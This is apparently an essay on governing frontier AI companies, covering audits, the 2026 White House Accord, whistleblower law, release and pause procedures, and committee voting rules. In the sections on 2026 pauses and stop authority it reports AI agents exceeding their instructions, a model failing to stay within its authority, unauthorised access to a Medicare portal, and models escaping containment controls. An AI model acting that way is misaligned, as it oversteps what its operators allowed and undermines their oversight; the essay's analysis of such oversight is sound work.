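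The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said their organisations followed it. The survey excluded people who did not know the model, and the respondents had a professional interest in it because internal audit is its third line. Schuett found no good study of whether the whole model works. The research on internal audit alone is more encouraging, but much of it measures opinions. In a study of 37 multinational companies in Germany, for instance, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. There is better evidence for the second line than for the three lines together, because Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks linked powerful risk officers to smaller losses.

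Critics of the model point out that the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it, and may lack the skill to notice what is missing. They also worry that people take less care when they know others will check their work. Auditors often arrive too late or side with management. An AI company can reduce some of these dangers by giving auditors their own access to test records and by letting only the board appoint and dismiss the head of audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that companies must balance independence against security when choosing between employees and outside firms as auditors. Employees are easier to trust with secrets, but they depend on the company for their careers. A board could use a small permanent team and bring in outside specialists for the hardest technical questions.

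### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They promised four layers of controls and audits, similar but not identical to the three lines.

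| Layer of the Accord | Closest part of the three lines model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use | First line | Names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | Somewhere between the second and third lines | No stated independence from management |
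| An external auditor or evaluator | Outside the three lines | A required layer, not an optional addition |
| An independent committee of the board | The board's oversight role | The committee must also ensure that problems get fixed |

The Accord's second layer is the weak point. The Accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, has one internal team check the controls and make sure that any problems are fixed. The three lines model would split this work, because a team that designs a repair has a reason to find that the repair works. The board committee receives reports from internal auditors, which suggests that the team should have some independence, but a company could place the team under the executive in charge of product launches and still claim to comply.

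The Accord is stronger than the basic model in requiring an outside check, but it does not establish who is qualified to carry one out. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right about the gap. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves, so the companies under audit will help decide what an audit involves. This collaboration may also be legally risky. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

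The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called it "morally binding", but Business Standard points out that it creates no new legal duty. He also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, but according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the White House had released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. Shareholders or customers might sue a company that lied about its compliance, though that is much less direct than a fine for failing to comply.

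The Accord originally had no deadlines either. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. This order is unfortunate because, at a company with no suitable committee yet, executives will probably choose the auditor a month before the first meeting of the directors who are supposed to oversee that auditor.

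It is too early to say how much effect the Accord has had. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the Accord calls for. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had safety committees before they signed. Alphabet and Meta would have to change more if they still rely on the audit and risk committees they described in 2025.

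### Who pays the outside auditor, and who sees the report

An evaluator tests a model to find out what it can do, while an auditor checks a company's conduct against a set of rules. The evaluation group METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic but does not consider itself an auditor. Outside evaluators and auditors usually need the company's permission to see anything important, and they may see only a snapshot of work that changes every week.

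Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York don't require audits. From 1 January 2028, a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year.

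The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company cannot make the fee depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. But the company may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read them on its premises.

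Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details. The law does not require the auditor to give the board the full report. This omission is strange, since directors can act on the report and there is no need to redact it for them. A board should insist on receiving it directly from the auditor, before management can ask for changes.

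The audit is also limited to whether the company has published a safety framework with the required contents, followed it and met the law's other disclosure requirements. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail, but does not have to judge whether the framework's limits are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. If a company skips the audit, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest companies covered and a trivial share for the largest.

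### What happens when companies choose their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The plants had to commission pollution audits, and under the ordinary system each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

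The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants in this group reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment does not show which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, so repeating an AI auditor's work would cost more and give less conclusive results.

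Bond ratings show a similar pattern in a wealthier industry. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

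Some research on financial audits is more reassuring. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress and found no sign that auditors who earned more from a company were less willing to warn that it might fail. This is probably because large accounting firms have thousands of clients, a valuable reputation and a real risk of lawsuits. AI auditors have much weaker reasons to resist pressure. Only a few companies can buy their most important work, so losing one could ruin an auditor, and a bad audit may go undiscovered for years.

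Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. California's new process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring mention, may help exclude incompetent firms. It would be better still if a regulator assigned auditors from an approved list and paid them with fees collected from the industry. A company can do part of this without a new law by having its safety committee choose the auditor for a single fixed term of several years. Management then couldn't reward a lenient report with another contract or punish a harsh one by ending the current contract.

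### Letting staff go around their managers

Even a good annual audit will miss a problem that appears and leads to a release between visits, but staff may notice it the same day. California's law on the largest AI developers, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling a manager with authority over them, the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of this law by the company or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who makes a report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

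Illinois will introduce very similar protections on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. American federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff could use that law now that the company has held its share sale, but only if the danger involved something like a false statement to investors.

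These protections leave out many people and problems. In Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who doesn't work on safety but finds alarming evidence by accident may have to rely on older, more general laws. Neither state's AI law specifically protects someone who goes to a journalist. A quarterly report to directors is too slow if the company plans to release the model next week.

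Legal protection does not stop all retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their job change significantly. A lawsuit can compensate them years later, but that prospect may not persuade someone with millions of dollars in unsold shares to speak.

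Schuett suggests making internal audit the contact point for reports, since it is independent of the managers whom a report might accuse. This works only if the auditors are in fact independent. It would be safer to send each serious report within a day to the head of audit and a named member of the safety committee at the same time, so that neither could suppress it unnoticed. The company should also tell staff in writing that no exit agreement or share plan restricts what they may tell directors or regulators.

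Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Staff who trust a channel probably use it more, which gives managers a chance to fix problems early. If a company with thousands of employees and several major releases a year receives no safety reports, its committee should find out whether staff know the channel exists and feel safe using it before it treats the lack of reports as good news.

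## Writing the procedure for releasing, pausing and restarting a model

A warning does little good unless it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. AI companies set out who has that authority mainly in their safety frameworks. These documents list dangerous capabilities and give procedures for deciding what to do when a model has one.

### From test results to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In a separate document on complying with new laws, OpenAI (2026) said this framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

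A new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. They decide beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study.
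3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each possibility, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. That person may accept the remaining risk.
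5. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Since the October 2025 restructuring, the committee has also been able to halt a release itself.

The Safety Advisory Group has little independence. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its chair and members to one-year terms and can make a decision without the group. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster". It is reasonable to stop advisers from blocking a decision by never finishing their advice, but a deadline would do this just as well. The chief executive could then go ahead without advice only after the deadline.

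The framework also does not require OpenAI to tell the safety committee whenever the chief executive rejects the group's advice. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. It promises to publish its reasons for major releases. It does not specifically require the chief executive to write down why they departed from the advice, although that explanation is the most useful thing for a director to read. A single page, completed before the release, would be enough. It would contain the recommendation, any dissent, the decision, the reasons for it and the name of the person who made it.

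### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, follows individual releases less closely. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on all its public models and some of those it uses only internally, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it implies for development and release. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. Anthropic could easily add one that requires both to approve a release.

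Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after these two people have approved it. But if the argument that rivals' models would pose similar risks anyway plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto, which they lack over most of the chief executive's decisions. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy, so one of the two people whose decision the veto would check may also decide whether it applies.

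When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it publishes an analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Managers may act on the risk sooner, but outsiders may not hear about it until the model has been in use for weeks.

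Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a corporate governance body would review the case and that a model would be generally released only if that body approved. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to decide explicitly whether each risk was acceptable. It also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reached certain thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

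On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's procedure, because the reviewers must approve a release, not only advise on it. But outsiders cannot easily tell who the reviewers are. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in its February 2025 framework, then replaced them that September with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, has a new governance section. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section thin and criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

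| | Who advises | Who decides | Who can override | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board and its safety committee | The group's advice and reasoning, with published reasons for major releases |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and staff who criticise their draft | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board. The Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | A Risk Report, which at least 200 employees see in full and the public sees with redactions |
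| Google DeepMind | The teams that write the safety case | A governance body that the September 2025 framework did not name | Senior management and Alphabet's board, under their general powers | The safety case |

### How the frameworks score on governance

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent on each criterion. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

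Overall, Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33 per cent, the two highest scores, while the median was 18 per cent. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35 per cent and Google DeepMind 12 per cent. Results were very uneven on the criteria closest to a release decision.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each risk | Microsoft, 75% | Nine of the 12 scored 25% or less |
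| A committee of managers devoted to risk | G42, an Emirati company, 90% | Nine scored zero |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored zero |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, a Korean company, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |
| A policy of halting development if safeguards are inadequate | Four companies, 50% | Eight scored 25% or less |

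Companies are evidently better at writing down how they approve a model than what would make them stop. Most use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss a pause. Stelling and colleagues also found that wording can weaken over time. In several places, xAI's February 2025 draft said what the company "would" do, but the final version that August said what it "may" do.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a careless company with a well-written document may outscore a careful one that publishes little. A clear rule also scores highly even if it is a poor one. OpenAI, for example, got 75 per cent for its go/no-go procedure, which lets one executive overrule the advisers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. Anthropic came first for its policy as it stood in May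 2025, but the policy has since been completely rewritten, so that ranking does not apply to the current version.

Their most useful result is that a company could score 75 per cent on governance by copying the best rule any of the 12 had published on each criterion, against a median of 20 per cent. The gap is much smaller for risk analysis, where the best combination would score only 39 per cent. A company can appoint a risk officer or set up a committee without new science, but nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI.

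### Fixed thresholds and judgement

Fixed thresholds appeal to a board because the directors choose them in advance and outsiders can check whether the company kept to them. However, it is hard to find something to measure. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in AI research is whether a model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. If "several months" means three, the company would go through about three generations of models before the test was met. OpenAI has an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but recognising one would require judgement.

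Anthropic (2026) ran into the same difficulty in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement. Under the July wording, a model that greatly speeds up research does not count if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace constant.

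These changes may all be improvements, but the threshold also determines when some of Anthropic's other promises apply. For instance, the company must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and leaves out important information, so a small change in the threshold's definition can postpone the review.

A precise rule can also be a bad one. Anthropic at first required a full set of tests every three months. In 2024, it admitted finishing one set three days late and said the extra time had produced better tests. It had also found that the short interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over improving their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The extension was probably sensible, though a company looking for an excuse to test less could have given the same explanation.

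Reaching a threshold should stop a release automatically, and the people in charge should also be free to stop a model that has not reached one. Some thresholds will turn out to be too strict, so the procedure must include a way to relax them, but it should be slow. The board would have to approve the change and publish its reasons, and the new threshold would not apply to any model already under test.

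### Anthropic's pause pledge

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause the development and release of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed the company to take interim measures that reduced the risk to acceptable levels if a model's required safeguards were not ready at once. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

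Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky had made much the same argument in his 80,000 Hours interview.

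The argument works only if a pause raises the risk at other companies by enough to outweigh the risk it removes. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk at each of the other four from 2 per cent to more than about 2.5 per cent. If the company that pauses had a risk of 1 per cent to begin with, half that of the others, the threshold is about 2.25 per cent. A rise of this size is possible, for example if rivals depend on the careful company's safety research, but it is not obvious that it would happen, and a pause might instead encourage some rivals to slow down.

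Stelling and colleagues also warn that when companies all judge their risks relative to competitors, one company's lower standards lower the baseline for the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all allowed such comparisons, though OpenAI's version has better limits than most. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

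Anthropic kept two narrower commitments to delay. First, if it has a model above its research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay its own model until it can match them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against even one careless company, when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

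In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause when it thinks this appropriate, and under its current policy, it would strongly consider doing so in other cases. This is better than nothing, but a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it binds a company when it would prefer not to pause. Under the old policy, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a rule. Now that person has to persuade the chief executive that a pause is justified, probably when the chief executive least wants one.

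To its credit, Anthropic published long explanations of the change, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust new powers to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A short unconditional pause would be a reasonable compromise. Anthropic could promise to stop for 30 days whenever its safeguards fall short, and use the time to tell governments and competitors what it had found. It would lose only a small part of any lead, and others would have a chance to match the pause before it decided whether to continue.

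### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In August, it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions, and it then paused training of its most advanced models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

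This was a serious step for a company with so much revenue at stake, but the condition is too vague to serve as a restart rule. It doesn't specify who must be confident or on what evidence. A chief executive who became confident after two days would satisfy it, as would a safety committee that became confident after a three-month investigation.

A few days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the company had to balance keeping a model within the tasks its user has authorised with making sure it does not give up as soon as something gets difficult. The new model was more persistent than earlier ones and not good enough at staying within its authority. CBS News reported that OpenAI had decided not to release it, while Beaumont described a delay prompted by researchers' concerns.

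Neither account names the person who decided, or mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Under OpenAI's framework, Sam Altman or someone he designated would normally have made the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. A company that stopped only when a model crossed a threshold might well have released this one, because Jain's reason does not match any of the framework's three categories of dangerous capability.

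The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team affects an earlier stage of the procedure, when staff gather evidence for the advisory group. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but according to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these research leaders all report to Jain.

Specialists may well do better work on each subject, but everyone could miss a risk that spans two of them. OpenAI's framework describes one such risk, in which a model that is good at both hacking and working alone for long periods gets around the controls the company relies on to contain every other risk. The Safety Advisory Group could look for such combinations, but it needs someone to put them in a report. Much of the evidence also passes through one executive, Jain. A separate route from the research leaders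 to the safety committee would protect the committee against a mistake by Jain, and Jain from suspicion if a release went wrong.

### One person to stop, several to restart

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, test or release immediately, without a vote. A company should give this power to individuals but require several people to agree before work resumes, because a delay in stopping can allow harm to grow, whereas a delay in restarting usually means losing money and time.

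In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had no adequate procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency. Technicians tried to repair the system while it kept trading, and one of their repairs made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An employee with clear authority to disconnect the system might have saved most of that money by doing so after five minutes, even without understanding the fault.

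People who have the power to stop a model also have to be willing to use it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance if the aircraft is too high or too fast. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews did so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Nearly all the others landed safely, which probably taught the pilots that they could ignore the rule. AI staff who continue after an alarming test and see no harm may learn the same thing. A company can counter this by promising the people who hold the power, in writing, that it will never punish a stop made in good faith, and by not tying their bonuses to a launch date.

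The more people who can halt a training run, the more likely it is that someone will halt one by mistake. If 500 employees could each halt a run, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake in a given month, the chance of at least one mistaken halt that month would be about 39 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 2 per cent. It therefore makes sense to let a small group of trained people, who take turns on call, halt a run immediately, and to let everyone else demand a decision from them within the hour.

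Those people should be readier to stop a training run than to cut off a released model. Suppose a day's halt to a training run wastes $1 million of computing time. If the halt would prevent an accident that costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that accident is above 0.1 per cent. Cutting off a released model is harder to justify on a faint suspicion, since hospitals or other customers may depend on it. The company can reduce the disruption by keeping an older and better understood model ready as a replacement, or by switching off only the dangerous function.

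More people should take part in the decision to restart a model because the obvious explanation for a problem is often incomplete. On 22 February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at a nuclear reactor in Salem, New Jersey. An operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff did not realise that the automatic system had failed, and they restarted the reactor. Three days later, the system failed again, and operators again shut the reactor down by hand. Nobody was hurt. American regulators then told nuclear plants to have a systematic procedure for reviewing each unplanned shutdown before a restart.

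An AI company's review should establish what caused the problem and whether other models or training runs have the same fault. Someone who did not design the repair should test it. Within a day, the people who ordered the halt should write down what evidence would justify a restart, before the downsides of waiting start to affect their judgement. They can revise these criteria as they learn more, as long as they record why.

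The person who ordered the halt should have the right to a written answer to any remaining concerns, but not a permanent veto, which would let one mistaken or stubborn employee stop a project forever. The procedure should set a date by which the restart group must meet, and send the case to the full board if the group cannot agree. The halt should not expire on its own, because managers who wanted to resume could then avoid holding the meeting and wait. Requiring more people to agree makes a premature restart less likely, but it also lets more people withhold their agreement to get something unrelated. The right number depends on how often each of them is likely to be wrong.

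### Setting response times and powers beforehand

The frameworks give little guidance on acting quickly. OpenAI has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly. The Safety Advisory Group handles the report urgently, and its chair should coordinate with the company's leadership on any immediate response. But the framework sets no specific time limit and does not let the chair stop anything alone. If the chief executive cannot be reached and has not designated a deputy, it is unclear whether anyone else can act.

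A company could settle these questions with a short table that its board approves once a year. The times below are only examples.

| What has happened | Who can stop it alone | How quickly | Who must agree to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test enters an outside computer system | Any safety or security engineer on call | Within minutes | The head of risk, the head of the team running the model and the safety committee |
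| A test during training suggests that a model has reached a threshold | The head of testing or the head of risk | The same day | The head of risk and the safety committee |
| A released model gives users dangerous help | An engineer on call can switch off the function. The head of risk can withdraw the model | Within hours | The chief executive and the head of risk |
| An employee reports a serious fault just before a launch | The head of risk or any member of the safety committee | Before the launch | Everyone whose approval the launch originally needed |

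Each person in the table needs a named deputy and the means to carry out the order, including access to the computers. The company's contracts with its cloud suppliers should specify whose instructions the suppliers must follow, so that they do not wait for a call from the chief executive.

The company also needs deadlines for telling people outside it about an incident. In 2026, OpenAI learned of access to an Australian Medicare portal weeks before it told the Australian government. Investigators usually want to understand an incident before they describe it to anyone, but the operator of the affected system may need to protect it straight away. European data protection law generally requires organisations to report a serious breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, but lets them send further details later. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical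 safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An AI company could adopt the 72-hour limit for any unauthorised access to someone else's system, and a shorter limit if the access is ongoing. The head of security should be able to send the first notice without approval from the chief executive or the communications team, who have reasons to prefer a delay. If the head of security decides not to send a notice, they should give the safety committee their reasons before the deadline.

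Finally, the company should practise the procedure. OpenAI planned regular safety drills in the first version of its framework, but in the 2025 version it gave them lower priority than continuous testing of its safeguards. Those tests can show whether a safeguard works, but not whether an engineer on duty at night knows that she may shut down an expensive training run without asking anyone. Nvidia's framework does include regular drills, according to Stelling and colleagues. The company should end each drill by actually halting a small training run and meeting to restart it, so that it can compare the time each step took with the limits in its table.

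## Choosing a voting rule

A company that has several people vote on a release or a restart must decide how many of them have to approve it. If it requires more approvals, the group will stop more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. The right number depends on how often each member is wrong, whether members tend to be wrong together, and which mistake does more harm.

### The jury theorem

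Nicolas de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members' mistakes are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. Its accuracy rises with each pair of members added and approaches certainty as the group grows.

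Take a safety committee of five that votes on whether to release a model. Each member reaches the right conclusion 70 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. The majority is right if three, four or five members are right, so its accuracy is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837, or 83.7 per cent.

If committee members vote independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote would be right 78.4 per cent of the time with three members and about 92 per cent with 11. But if each member were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five would be right about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than any member alone.

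The theorem also requires a right answer that does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that in politics the problem is often that the question is ambiguous rather than that it has no right answer. On a board, one director might take "safe enough" to mean no worse than rival models, while another takes it to mean a negligible chance of catastrophe. They would then be voting on different questions, and their combined votes would give little information about either. This is another reason to settle the acceptable level of risk before voting on a particular model.

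### How many votes to require

A majority vote in the five-member committee approves 16.3 per cent of unsafe models. If the committee requires four votes, it approves 3.1 per cent of them, and if it requires all five, 0.24 per cent. But these stricter rules also approve fewer safe models. The last two columns of this table show the total harm from 100 decisions, half of them about unsafe models. They count each refusal of a safe model as 1 and each approval of an unsafe model as 10 or 20.

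| Votes required | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Harm if an unsafe approval counts as 10 | Harm if it counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 83.7% | 90 | 171 |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 52.8% | 39 | 54 |
| Five of five | 0.24% | 16.8% | 43 | 44 |
| Never release | 0% | 0% | 50 | 50 |

Requiring four of five votes is best at a ratio of 10, where unanimity is only slightly worse and a simple majority does more than twice as much harm. At a ratio of 20, unanimity is best. A committee unsure of the ratio should therefore lean towards the stricter rule.

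The best threshold for other ratios follows from the odds that the model is safe. A member is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to vote yes on a safe model as on an unsafe one. A no vote is equally strong evidence in the other direction, so one yes and one no cancel out, and only the margin between them matters. If the yes votes lead by *m*, then

odds that the model is safe = odds before the vote × (7/3)ᵐ.

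If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, a three-to-two vote for release makes the odds about 2.3 to 1 that it is safe. A four-to-one vote makes them 12.7 to 1, and a unanimous vote makes them 69 to 1. Release does less expected harm than refusal only if these odds are higher than the ratio of the harm from an unsafe approval to the harm from a needless refusal. A simple majority is therefore enough for ratios up to 2.3, four votes for ratios up to 12.7, and five for ratios up to 69. Above that, this committee should not release the model even if everyone votes yes.

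English criminal law has long treated one kind of error as worse than the other. William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* treats his maxim as a reason to give more weight to avoiding wrongful convictions, which makes it natural to require more votes to convict. For an AI model, the ratio depends partly on whether the company can withdraw it and how many people it could harm. If a more careless rival would fill the gap, as Karnofsky fears, a needless refusal does more harm and the ratio is lower.

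The odds that a model is safe before the vote matter just as much. If nine in ten models that reach the committee are safe, because staff have already rejected the worst ones, the prior odds are 9 to 1. A three-to-two vote in favor raises them to 21 to 1, so a simple majority is enough even if approving an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. But a committee should not assume that the nine-in-ten rate from earlier, weaker models applies to the first model that could do serious damage.

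Larger groups need a smaller fraction of votes than smaller ones. At even prior odds and a ratio of 20, a six-to-three vote on a board of nine is not enough, because a margin of three gives odds of only 12.7 to 1. A ten-to-five vote on a board of 15 is also a two-thirds majority, but it is enough because the margin is five. Companies usually write supermajority rules as fractions, so they should recheck them whenever the board changes size.

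### When one briefing misleads everyone

These calculations fail if the members make the same mistake. Directors who form their views separately and vote in secret may still err together because they all read the same papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members may also share errors because they rely on the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or are working in the same bad conditions, such as a noisy room.

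Suppose the committee's briefing has a 20 per cent chance of misleading all five members into the wrong answer. Otherwise, each member is right 87.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), so their individual records would look the same as those of the first committee. But the majority is now right only 78.7 per cent of the time. Adding members cannot raise this above 80 per cent, because a misleading briefing would mislead them too.

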